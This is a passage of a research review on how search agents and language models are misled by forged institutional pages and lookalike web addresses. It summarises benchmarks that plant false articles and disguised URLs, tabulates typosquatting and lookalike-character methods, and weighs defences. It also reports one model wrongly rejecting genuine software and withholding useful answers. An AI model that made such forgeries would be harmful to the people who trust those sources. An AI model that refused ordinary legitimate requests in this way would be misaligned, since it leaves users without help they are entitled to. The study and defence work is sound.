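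With the claims held constant, a senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by about three percentage points overall. Acceptance rose for the discharge notes and the invented cases but did not change materially for the forum rumours. Differences in prompt wording may explain part of the increase. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine gives, the neutral prompt asks the model to look for incorrect information, whereas the clinician prompt asks whether the statement is correct, which may invite agreement.

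The study shows that many models overlook a plausible false detail in a document written like a hospital's. But the researchers put the notes directly into the prompt, so the models could not check a web address, compare the notes with a genuine version or search. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would choose Riverside's page over an impersonator's copy.

### The same falsehood from different sources

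In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the false conclusion the same and changed who appeared to support it. They tested deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, a language model wrote research papers, blogs, news articles or social media posts supporting one false conclusion. It attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low authority, whose names it also generated.

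The researchers added these documents to the agents' search results. They counted a failure only when the final report endorsed the false conclusion, not when it merely mentioned it. No reports endorsed the conclusion without the added documents, but 54.7% did when a single one was added.

The table gives the failure rates with three added documents. The middle column shows the average across six combinations of open-source agent software and language model, and the last column is for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

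| Apparent source | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Post, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |

Replacing a low-authority institution with a high-authority one added about 15 points in the open-source agents and 46 in Gemini. This is the most direct evidence that official-looking sources make false content more persuasive. The format mattered too, but more formal formats weren't always more persuasive, since blogs did better than news articles.

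Some of the effect of format may come from apparent evidence, because the model wrote each document separately and a research paper has room for invented methods and data that a social media post lacks. This is less of a problem for the comparison between institutions, although the model may have written more convincingly for a prestigious one. Gemini also received the documents through its interface for a user's own sources, which it may treat differently from pages it finds online.

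Text credited to a prestigious source can also lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it otherwise answers correctly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models from the Qwen and OLMo families. They selected facts that a model got right in 30 of 30 attempts, then showed it text that pointed to a wrong answer. In one version, they took true statements about the right answer and substituted the wrong name. They credited the text to sources of low (such as friends), medium (blogs) or high prestige (academic papers and famous news outlets).

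Accuracy fell from about 100% to between 75% and 88%, depending on the model and the kind of fact. In Qwen3, the model used to compare levels of prestige, medium- and high-prestige sources lowered accuracy more than low-prestige ones.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which facts would give way. For each fact they wrote related questions, about eight on average, and combined the results into a neighbour-consistency score:

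S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of the m related questions correctly. Suppose a model always gets the main question right but answers three related ones correctly 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. The score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3)^(1/3), or 0.60. Under pressure from false sources, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to 79.2% for the facts in the bottom 35% of scores and to 87.2% for those in the top 35%.

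This suggests a forger would have more trouble with some subjects than others. Medical texts discuss the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen at length, so a model has probably learned many related facts. It may have learned nothing else about Riverside's clinic hours or referral rules, so a forger could easily falsify those.

Xu and colleagues also tried to make a model hold on to newly learned facts under pressure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it had not known, training it to give the same answer whatever background text came with the question. It then answered 93.0% of the questions correctly without interference, and 60.6% under pressure from false sources or from other agents that agreed on a wrong answer. With two ordinary training methods, accuracy under the same pressure was 30.9% and 33.4%. The improvement is large, but the method trains a model to keep its answer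 without teaching it to recognise a forgery. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it could also entrench errors against genuine corrections. In that case, the model would resist a hospital's updated advice as much as a forger's false advice.

### One false article among thousands

A search agent can look for other sources, which should protect it when only one page is false. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this in four invented webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. GPT-5 wrote the articles about fictional laws, companies and events, and some of the sites were unreliable by design. The researchers discarded any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

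Each search returned ten results. In half the trials, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. The true articles stayed in the index, and agents could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page visits. The researchers also prompted them to be sceptical and compare sources. Accuracy still fell from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5, from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, from 39.0% to 8.4% for o1 and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o.

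One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles correctly gave it as $2.5 million, but one false article gave it as $8.7 million and called the lower figure a common mistake. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

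The agents hardly changed their behaviour when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page visits per question without it and 6.61 with it. The agents' stated confidence stayed high even though their accuracy fell sharply, so users could not have relied on it to spot wrong answers.

People did far better. On a sample of 50 questions, with the same search tool, they were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it. This shows that the questions were answerable, as Shah and Ozgur intended, but the sample was small and came from one of the four webs. Participants also seem to have answered each question under both conditions, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

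The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of looking official. In the example about the fine, the false article appeared on a low-credibility site and claimed to reveal what the Treasury didn't want readers to know. Its only authority cue was a citation of a nonexistent compliance review. A forgery can evidently succeed without looking like an institution's page, as long as it is specific and relevant.

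Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents rely too heavily on the first result, but they tested only that position. Zhu and colleagues later found evidence against this explanation. Their failure rates were 66.2% with false documents at the front of the results, 65.5% with them spread throughout and 64.5% with them at the back. Timing had a much larger effect. Documents that arrived before or during the research, when agents could still find something better, misled them in 40.5% and 44.2% of reports. Those that arrived just before the final writing misled them in 85.5%.

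### More searching helps

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSearch*, examined how much the search method matters. They tested 17 models on 300 cases, divided equally among misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and hidden instructions. For each case, OpenAI's o4-mini devised a realistic question, a harmful outcome and guidelines for a website that might cause it. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote the site without being told to make it persuasive. The researchers added the site to the end of the genuine results for the first search only.

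They kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, produced the harmful outcome with the site and avoided it without the site. The results for GPT-4.1-mini depended on the method:

- 90.5% were unsafe when the system ran one search using the user's exact words
- 77.8% were unsafe when the model could choose up to three searches
- 57.4% were unsafe when deep research software planned the searches and reviewed what it found

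Other models were much safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing its own searches, gave unsafe responses in 4.6% of cases.

These percentages overstate the effect of an average bad website, because every site in the test had already misled Qwen3-8B. They are more useful for comparing methods. When GPT-4.1-mini could make up to nine searches but chose when to stop, 74.3% of its responses were unsafe. When the software made it use all nine, 36.7% were. This fits the finding in *Synthetic Web* that agents stop searching too soon.

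Misinformation was the most effective of the five risks, while hidden instructions were among the least effective. GPT-5 never followed a hidden instruction when it chose its own searches, but it remained vulnerable to other risks. Developers have trained models to ignore commands hidden in web pages. The forged warfarin page makes a false statement but contains no command, so this training does not apply to it. Forged notices that contain a request for action are a different problem.

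Dong and colleagues tried two defences. A reminder that websites may be unreliable had little effect. A filter that used GPT-4.1-mini to remove suspicious pages before the agent read them cut unsafe responses by roughly half, although it caught only 44.2% of the bad sites. GPT-4.1-mini could identify some of these sites when that was its only task, yet it often relied on them when answering a question. Most of the sites it caught had few features meant to make them look reliable, so a copy of a real hospital's website would be harder to spot.

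Zhu and colleagues had similarly mixed results with DeerFlow, one of the open-source agents they tested. Without a defence, 60% to 76% of its reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the language model. Instructing the agent to verify evidence throughout its research reduced this to between 37% and 57%, and adding a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences worked best for two of the three models, but the third did worse with both than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

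Unreliable pages can change an answer even when nobody has planted them. In a smaller test, Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without a real web search. The search reversed 46 answers. In most of those cases, the new answer was more accepting of a risky or unproven treatment.

### Forged institutions and newer models

Most of the models that Zhu and colleagues used date from 2026, so the problem persists in newer models. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports lower failure rates from a wider test. The researchers tried to make 13 models recommend particular products or services in answer to questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In one attack, they replaced the top search result with a forged institutional source that had a plausible address, false credentials and academic formatting.

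This attack succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. It never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4-mini, but it worked on Gemini 3 Flash 27.3% of the time. The researchers invented the institutions and did not imitate government or university domains, so the attack is more like making up a "Riverside Institute for Safe Medicines" than copying Riverside's website.

The forged institution was more effective when other sources appeared to support it. Three apparently independent sources succeeded 24.8% of the time. The rate rose to 37.2% when a review cited the institution and a forum post cited both, although the same forger made all three claims. On Gemini 3 Flash, repeating the same institutional source made little difference, but increasing the number of apparently independent sources from one to three raised the success rate from 39% to 77%. By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that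 one account repeating itself was almost as persuasive as two accounts, so repetition bias may be weaker in a full search than in a choice between bare tables.

As agents improve, a forger may need other pages to back up the forged one. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that newer agents follow up and cross-check, which often reduces the influence of a single planted page. Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can add one coordinated page to the results of every search. For Riverside, the forger would need several forged or complicit sites that repeat the false advice, not just one copy of the hospital's page.

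The two most resistant models seem to have succeeded for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. That approach works for a question about well-known products, but it wouldn't help a patient who asks what a particular local hospital advises.

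The software around a model also affects how vulnerable it is. Chen and colleagues ran three of the more vulnerable models inside OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act as a personal assistant. The forged institution became less effective against DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7, by 11.4 and 9.1 points, but 31.8 points more effective against Gemini 3 Flash. Chen and colleagues did not identify which part of the software was responsible. A safety result for a model on its own may not hold for a product built on it.

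Chen and colleagues also looked for false rejections in a small side test about add-ons for OpenClaw. Given ten sets of genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe eight times and never gave a useful answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When the researchers planted three sources promoting a nonexistent add-on, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the add-on every time and supplied the install command. Claude's caution depended partly on the stakes. When the researchers rewrote four scenarios so that the add-on could only read information, such as flight prices, Claude's false rejections fell from 80% to zero, but it still withheld a useful answer 75% of the time.

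## Can models tell a genuine web address from a lookalike?

A forger can copy a hospital's logo, wording and layout exactly, but not its web address, because a registrable domain has only one owner at a time. A model that read addresses reliably could reject riverside-hospitai.example however good the copy was. It would have to detect small differences in spelling and identify the hospital's real address. The models researchers have tested are unreliable at both.

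### Ways to imitate an address

The table shows six imitations of riverside-hospital.example. The last column gives the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the real domain name into the imitation. Each change inserts, deletes or replaces one character, or swaps two adjacent ones.

| Method | Example | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling (typosquatting) | riverside-hospitai.example | 1 |
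| Added word (combosquatting) | riverside-hospital-portal.example | 7 |
| Lookalike character | riverside-hospitаl.example, with a Cyrillic "а" | 1 |
| Another ending | riverside-hospital.test | 0, since only the ending differs |
| Trusted name in the subdomain | riverside-hospital.example.patient-login.test | Large, since the registrable domain is patient-login.test |
| Trusted name in the path | patient-login.test/riverside-hospital.example | Large, for the same reason |

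Lookalike characters fool people more than software because a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" look the same on screen, but computers store them as different characters. *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (2025) describes attackers who register domain names that differ from the original only in this way. To counter this, modern browsers show such names in Punycode, an encoding that uses only plain letters, digits and hyphens. The Riverside forgery would appear as xn--riverside-hospitl-74n.example.

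A lookalike address with a different ending can fool people because they are unsure which ending is right and assume that any domain containing a brand's name belongs to the brand, according to *DomainLynx* (2024). Genuine government sites can also have unexpected endings. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) used two official lists of US government websites, one with nearly 10,000 .gov domains and another with 9,200 sites outside .gov and .mil. A model that accepted only .gov and .mil addresses would reject every site on the second list.

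### What the counts mean for filters

Misspellings are the easiest imitations to predict. In *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes*, Agten, Joosen and colleagues (2015) generated likely typing errors for the 500 most popular websites, such as a missing letter, a doubled letter or a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. They visited the resulting 28,179 names daily for seven months in 2013, and 17,172 led to a working internet address at least once. Of the 500 sites, 477 had at least one misspelling classed as malicious, a broad label that included pages of advertising and domains offered for sale. The owners of 344 sites had registered no misspellings for protection.

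A simple filter can flag any new name that is only a few character edits away from a known one. Riverside's name has 18 characters, and only about 1,360 valid names are one edit away, so a computer can list them all. But riverside-hospitai.example would not appear on a list of typing errors like the one Agten and colleagues used, because "i" and "l" are not neighbours on the keyboard. Such a list covers the mistakes that typosquatters wait for people to make, but a forger who relies on search needs a name that looks right at a glance.

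Nobody can list every word that an impersonator might add to a trademark. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017) searched 468 billion DNS records covering almost six years. They found 2.7 million combosquatting domains for 268 popular trademarks, about 100 times the number of typosquatting domains. Half added no more than eight characters to the trademark. A filter that flags names within one or two edits of a real one would miss riverside-hospital-portal.example. Raising the limit to eight edits would make the filter useless for short names, since eight replacements can turn any eight-letter name into any other.

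Searching for a trademark inside longer domain names finds lookalikes that add words to it, but it also finds innocent names. Kintis and colleagues had to exclude Bing, which is part of "plumbing", and Citi, which is part of "cities". Even among the 2.7 million domains they kept, blocklists, malware records and similar sources linked only about 21,000 to abuse. Those sources are incomplete and often slow, so the true number is probably higher.

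Roberts, Goldschlag and colleagues (2019), in *You Are Who You Appear to Be*, looked for trusted names in subdomains by searching about 1.5 billion website certificates, the files that let a browser encrypt a connection and show a padlock. Automated issuers check that an applicant controls a domain, but not that the applicant is the institution the domain resembles, so the owner of patient-login.test could get a certificate for the Riverside forgery. After removing cases with a likely innocent explanation, the researchers found 256,045 names that contained the full address of one of the 100,000 most popular websites.

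They also compared three methods across 407 popular domains and asked 244 people whether various addresses belonged to a named organisation. Each person saw six imitations of each kind.

| Method | Names on certificates | Flagged as unsafe by Google | Wrong answers from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 225,985 | 0.72% | 13% |
| Added word | 1,134,106 | 1.31% | 19% |
| Trusted name in the subdomain | 125,199 | 6.17% | 29% |

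Names with added words outnumbered misspelled names by only five to one here, so the ratio depends heavily on what researchers count. Names with a trusted address in the subdomain were the rarest of the three types but the most likely to be unsafe, and edit distance does not help find them. Names with lookalike characters fooled people 33% of the time, but only 5% when written in Punycode.

Attackers still often add words to a real site's name. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found the name of a popular website in 114,034 attack domains, or 8.4% of its collection. WhatsApp's name appeared in 19,511 of them. The study searched for correctly spelled names, so its figure leaves out most misspellings.

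Few counts of lookalike domains cover health bodies. The best is from the Netherlands, where SIDN, which runs the .nl domain, and a cybersecurity centre for the care sector reviewed roughly 2,900 domains. SIDN's *Study finds half of care-sector domain names have administrative issues* describes just over 2% of the names as potentially malicious, most of them based on the names of hospitals and university medical centres. It puts typosquatting at 10% for university medical centres and roughly 7% for hospitals and youth care organisations, but doesn't explain what these are percentages of. SIDN (2026) reports that more care institutions now register variants of their own names, but that many still know little about variants registered by others. None of these studies gives a separate count of imitations of government bodies.

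### Why spelling is hard for a language model

Before a language model processes a web address, software called a tokeniser divides the text into tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters, and replaces each token with a number. The division varies between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini. A common word such as "hospital" may be a single token, while "hospitai" probably breaks into several. The model therefore gets different numbers for the two words, but the numbers don't show that only one letter has changed. The model can work that out only if it has learned how its tokens are spelled.

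Khan and colleagues suggest tokenisation may help explain why GPT-4.1 Nano trusted Associated Press Fact Check less under its handle than under its full name, but they did not test this.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on spelling tasks. Several were almost perfect at identifying whether a word contained a given letter. Calculating the edit distance between two strings was much harder. After four worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B was right 89% of the time, and the other models between 0% and 43%. Checking an address is easier than calculating edit distance because the model only has to detect whether two strings differ.

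The results also support the idea that tokenisation is part of the problem. The models sometimes did significantly better on random strings than on English words of similar length, and much less often did worse. Random strings break into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for English, so more of their spelling is visible to the model. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy at counting the characters in an English word fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so length may explain some of this fall.

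It isn't clear that the strongest current models still have this weakness. In January 2026, *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reported that nine advanced models still struggled with basic character-level tasks, but more capable models have come out since. Larni and colleagues found that accuracy at counting characters rose with model size in the Qwen3.5 family, from 70% with 2 billion parameters to 96% with 27 billion. Developers could also add spelling information to each token's internal representation, which *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports improved models of several sizes, even on tests that had little to do with spelling. A model that can run code doesn't need to spell, because it can use a short program to compare two addresses exactly.

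### Knowing the real address

The address riverside-hospital-portal.example could be a forgery or the hospital's own patient portal, and a model could not tell which from the correct spelling. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) asked two Claude Sonnet models and two Gemini Flash models whether particular domains belonged to 36 heavily imitated brands. Given only the name, the models wrongly rejected 74% to 92% of the brands' genuine domains, but they rarely accepted a domain that belonged to somebody else.

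The genuine domains were unusually hard to recognize because they included names such as google2.com, which companies register to keep them away from attackers. A model can reasonably treat such a name as a lookalike, and the false rejection rate would probably be lower for institutions' main websites.

Looking up the domain's public registration record cut false rejections to between 20% and 33%. This comparison somewhat favours the lookup, because Mashood and Nabeel used the same kind of record to decide which domains were genuine. Web search did not help reliably, partly because the search tool often failed.

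Some models fail to recognise a lookalike address even when the prompt includes the official one. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) asked five models whether to raise an alert about invented addresses that imitated 64 brands. Each address combined a misspelled brand name with "developer-test". The researchers then added either a reassuring phrase, such as "not-phishing", or a similar phrase of the same length, such as "not-archived".

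In one test, Llama 3.3 70B's alert rate fell by 45.3 percentage points when a lookalike domain included a phrase like "not-phishing", even though the prompt gave the brand's official domain for comparison. Gemma 3 27B's alert rate never fell by more than 1.4 points when the prompt included the official domain, so not every model has this weakness. When the prompt left out the brand and its domain, words such as "official" had the opposite effect on Llama, raising its alert rate by 65.6 points. None of the lookalikes matched the official domain, so the added words should not have affected the answer.

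### MalURLBench

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of disguised addresses, with 61,845 addresses in ten scenarios, including parcel tracking, job searches and weather reports. The researchers took real malicious domains from public lists and changed only the text around them. Some addresses contained a reassuring sentence, such as "this-is-a-popular-food-delivery-service", and others a famous domain, such as www.google.com.

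Each address came in a short message that recommended it, often as an "official" page. The 12 models were told to assess the risk, and an attack succeeded if the model accepted the address. Success rates ranged from 32.9% against GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9% against Mixtral 8x7B. Reassuring sentences worked 71.5% of the time on average, and imitations of known websites 60.9%. Attacks succeeded most often in the weather scenario, at 82.9%, perhaps because models associate weather less with money or personal data.

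These rates are weak evidence of how a current search agent would treat the forged Riverside page. The models are old, and include GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3. A user gave the model the address, along with a recommendation, whereas a search agent finds addresses in its results. The instructions were also odd, since they told the model to apply a personality test and a police interrogation technique.

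The lowest scores depend partly on the method. When a model accepted no more than 10% of the addresses in a scenario, Kong and colleagues used another model to rewrite the disguises and then reported the higher rate. Before this step, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average across the ten scenarios was about 14%, compared with the published 32.9%. This is a fair way to test what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it makes the lowest scores a poor guide to how often ordinary disguises work.

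In the benchmark, the attacker could change only the subdomain, the path and the text after the question mark, so the registrable domain never imitated anything. Software could remove every disguise in the benchmark by discarding everything except the registrable domain. That would not help with an address like riverside-hospitai.example, where the disguise is in the registrable domain.

### URLGuard

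Kong and colleagues also trained a defence, URLGuard, to screen addresses before an agent opens them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023 that had accepted nearly every disguised address. The training set had only 280 examples, half normal addresses and half disguised ones based on the online shopping scenario, each with a written reason for its label. The researchers tested URLGuard on the other nine scenarios.

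| Scenario | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| News, customer service, parcel tracking and short videos | 94–99% | 0% |
| Job search | 98% | 1% |
| Food delivery | 94% | 5% |
| Concerts | 100% | 14% |
| Music | 100% | 61% |
| Weather | 100% | 70% |

The average fall was 81 percentage points, a large improvement from so few examples. Training can therefore teach even a weak model to reject a type of disguise, and what the model learns carries over to most new subjects. Weather was an exception, which the researchers attribute to the small training set.

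But the test does not show that URLGuard can tell genuine addresses from disguised ones. Kong and colleagues trained it on normal addresses but did not report how often it rejects them. False rejections are a real risk, since the detector that Luo and colleagues built often flagged harmless addresses. The new scenarios also used the same general methods of disguise as the training examples and included no misspelled or extended names.

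Models trained on web addresses can work well on familiar data and less well elsewhere. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) tested URLTran, a classifier fine-tuned on raw addresses. URLTran had the highest overall accuracy on two standard collections, but it missed about 20% of the phishing links in a collection from social media. Many of those links used address shorteners or pages hosted on platforms such as Google Sites, so the addresses contained few signs of phishing.

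### Exact matching

Once the hospital's real address is known, a program can check other addresses against it without any model training. The program extracts the registrable domain from each address, standardizes it and tests whether it is identical to riverside-hospital.example. All six forgeries in the first table fail this test, whatever reassuring words they contain. The program has to compare the whole registrable domain because searching for the hospital's address anywhere in the text would accept the subdomain and path forgeries.

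Exact matching depends on a complete and current list of official domains. If the list contains only an institution's main domain, the program will reject the institution's other genuine domains. SIDN notes that hospitals often have separate sites for annual reports, fundraising or patients' associations, many of them in the hospital's own style but run independently. Lists are also expensive to maintain and go out of date. In one Dutch case, an outside service provider registered a domain for a hospital and later let it lapse. An anonymous buyer then used the domain for a copy of the hospital's website that sold unregulated medication. A program whose list still included the domain would have accepted the copy as genuine, as with the expired journal domains that fraudsters bought.

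## What can training teach a model about sources, and what must it be told?

A program with an accurate list of official domains can flag riverside-hospitai.example, but this helps the patient only if the model receives the result. Otherwise, the model has only the words on the page. Training can change how the model responds to those words, but it can't supply information they don't contain.

### When forged and genuine pages look the same

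The forger might leave the warfarin advice alone and change only the clinic's telephone number, so that callers reach a swindler. If the system gives the model the page's text without its web address, and the real number never appeared in the model's training text, the model cannot tell the forgery from the original.

A language model computes its answer from its input, so it has to treat the two pages alike. If it rejects such pages with probability q, it wrongly rejects a fraction q of the genuine ones and wrongly accepts a fraction 1 − q of the forged ones. Training can change q, but lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount. For example, if 100 of 20,000 such pages are forged and the model learns to reject 10% of them all, it rejects 10 forged pages and 1,990 genuine ones.

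Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

odds of forgery after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | forged) / P(evidence | genuine)

When a forged page and a genuine one are equally likely to produce the evidence, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. The chance of forgery stays at its base rate, the share of such pages that are forged.

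This limit applies only where the input is uninformative, as with the telephone number. The false warfarin advice contradicts a great deal of medical text, so a capable model has evidence against it. But models can miss such evidence. Pradhan and Goley used fabricated statistics that were mathematically impossible, so a careful reader could have caught them. The researchers told models to think critically, to check that the numbers were consistent, or to follow a checklist that named the exact statistical tests. The last two instructions made some models trust the impossible statistics less, but every one of those models also trusted valid statistics less. Better training might correct that failure.

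### What an address check adds

An address check changes the input. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 200 pages bearing Riverside's name is forged, and that the check passes 99% of genuine pages and 1% of forgeries. Out of 20,000 pages, 100 would be forged and 19,900 would be genuine.

- **Failed checks.** 99 forgeries fail, and so do 199 genuine pages. A page that fails therefore has a 99 in 298 chance of being forged, or about 33%.
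- **Passed checks.** 1 forgery passes, along with 19,701 genuine pages. A page that passes has about a 0.005% chance of being forged.

Passing the check is strong evidence here that a page belongs to the hospital, but failing it is only a reason to look further. Two-thirds of the pages that fail are the hospital's own, perhaps because its fundraising site is missing from the list, so a model that treated every failure as proof of forgery would usually be wrong.

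The relevant base rate is the share of forgeries among the pages the system retrieves, not among all pages on the web. An attacker can raise it without creating more pages by getting one existing forgery to rank highly for a common question. The table keeps the check's accuracy constant and changes only the base rate.

| Forged share of retrieved pages | Chance of forgery after a failed check | Chance of forgery after a pass |
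|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 92% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 99% | 1% |

The last row describes a search that returns the real page and one copy. A pass there is about 200 times more likely to be a mistake than in the first row, but a pass is still reassuring.

Attackers can also make the check less accurate by switching to hacked hospital sites and expired official domains, which would let many more forgeries pass. If 1 in 200 sources were forged and 20% of forgeries passed, a source that passed would have a 0.1% chance of being forged, 20 times the original figure.

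Training data can teach a model the wrong base rate. Half the addresses in URLGuard's training set were disguised, a far higher share than a search agent is likely to encounter. A model trained on such data may learn to treat a failed check as near-certain proof that an address is disguised.

### Training a model to use credibility labels

Once a system has judged a page, it can attach its judgment as a label. Early models often made poor use of such labels. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a credibility level in front of each document and found that it had little effect on even the ChatGPT of the time. They developed a training method called credibility-aware generation to correct this.

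The training set consisted of existing questions and documents. Software scored each document or sentence for relevance to the question and labelled it as high, medium or low credibility. GPT-3.5 received the labelled documents and the correct answer, then wrote an explanation that referred to the labels. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models to produce these explanations. They report about 15,000 training examples, but the rows of their table add up to 27,440. Without one large biomedical collection, the total is 14,888, which may be the figure they meant.

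For testing, they combined relevance with two other factors. Relevance (R) and source reliability (S) each run from 1 for low to 3 for high. T is the document's age when the user asks the question, and the threshold is how long news on that subject stays current:

credibility = min( max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1), S )

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number. If a highly relevant article is four months old and news on its subject stays current for three, four divided by three rounds down to 1, so the score falls from 3 to 2. The article is then labeled medium if its source is reliable and low if it isn't. The rule takes the lower of the two numbers, so a fake article can't make up for an unreliable source by being fresh and relevant.

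The test closest to impersonation used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. Each came with a real news item and fake articles that supported a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 and Qwen wrote the fake articles. When three-quarters of the articles were fake, Mistral-7B scored 0.315 with the labels but no special training, and 0.613 after training. Guessing among the four options would score about 0.25.

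Some of this gain may come from fine-tuning in general. The researchers also trained the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the same questions without labels or explanations. When they added labels at test time, this model scored 0.383, compared with 0.213 for the untrained Llama and 0.442 for the one trained to use labels. Most of Llama's improvement therefore didn't depend on learning about credibility. There is no such comparison for Mistral.

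The models were trained only on relevance labels, yet they also used labels that reflected a source's reliability. This suggests that a model can learn a general habit of giving less weight to anything with a low label.

But the models did not detect any forgeries. Pan and colleagues had commissioned the fake articles, so they knew which ones to mark as unreliable. At Riverside, somebody would first have to discover that the page was forged. If the labelling software accepted the hospital's name as genuine, it would label the page highly reliable, and a model trained this way would rely on it more.

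Correct labels made a large difference in other tests too. For three sets of general questions, the researchers replaced the relevance software's labels with labels based on which passages actually supported the answer. Their 7-billion-parameter Llama model's average score rose by 14.4 points. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, its score rose from 0.340 to 0.626. The researchers concluded that inaccurate labels were a main limit on performance.

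### Good labels matter more than the method

A system can use labels without training the model at all. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, changed the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input influences the processing of the rest. These weights sit in many separate units called heads. To find the heads that mattered, the researchers reduced the influence of a false document in one head at a time and measured how much less likely the model became to give the false answer. They then scaled down low-credibility documents in the most influential heads. For a document with score s, the multiplier is:

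(s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In the main test, genuine documents scored 10 and the false one scored 1, so the false document's multiplier was zero. Llama2-13B correctly answered 62.5% of questions from a trivia collection when given four genuine documents, and 28.0% with a false one added. Putting the scores in the prompt lowered accuracy further, to 23.1%, while changing the attention weights instead raised it to 59.9%.

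Because the formula uses relative scores, it can reject a genuine page even when no forgery is present. If three genuine hospital pages score 10, 10 and 9, the third gets a multiplier of zero, just as a forgery would.

Deng and colleagues assumed that good credibility scores were available. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate them. They added one false document to each of 1,000 questions that require several facts. On the HotPotQA collection, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 49.9% to 19.3% with the false document. The table shows how far each method restored it. ReliableRAG, which has two versions, breaks documents into short factual statements and scores each one separately.

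| Method | Correct labels | Estimated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG, TBS version | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, SBS version | 55.1% | 32.3% |

Replacing estimated labels with correct ones raised accuracy by 10 to 23 points. The best method beat the worst by only 7 to 8 points with either kind of label. When the labels were estimated, putting them in the prompt came within two points of the best method.

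The model that Pan and colleagues had trained scored only 5.8% in this comparison, even when the labels were correct. This was partly because the scoring required an exact match. Jiang and colleagues note that the model had trouble following instructions and tended to add long explanations, which count as wrong under that rule. Pan and colleagues had accepted any response that contained the right answer. Even so, a model trained to use labels in one format may not work well in another system.

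A model produced the estimated labels by assessing whether each statement described real things and a true relationship between them. This could help with the warfarin claim, because the facts are widely known, but not with the clinic's telephone number. The method assesses what a page states, whereas checking the page's address gives evidence of who published it.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which multiplies each document's query-match score by a reliability value for its type of source. The tests covered only cases where the recorded source type correctly identified a document as unreliable. A forged page recorded as "hospital" would get the same reliability value as a real hospital page.

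### How much weight should a label carry?

Even an accurate label can mislead if a model gives it the wrong weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* provides a precise standard for questions with four possible answers. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, its endorsement should raise the log-odds of that answer by:

log( 3r / (1 − r) )

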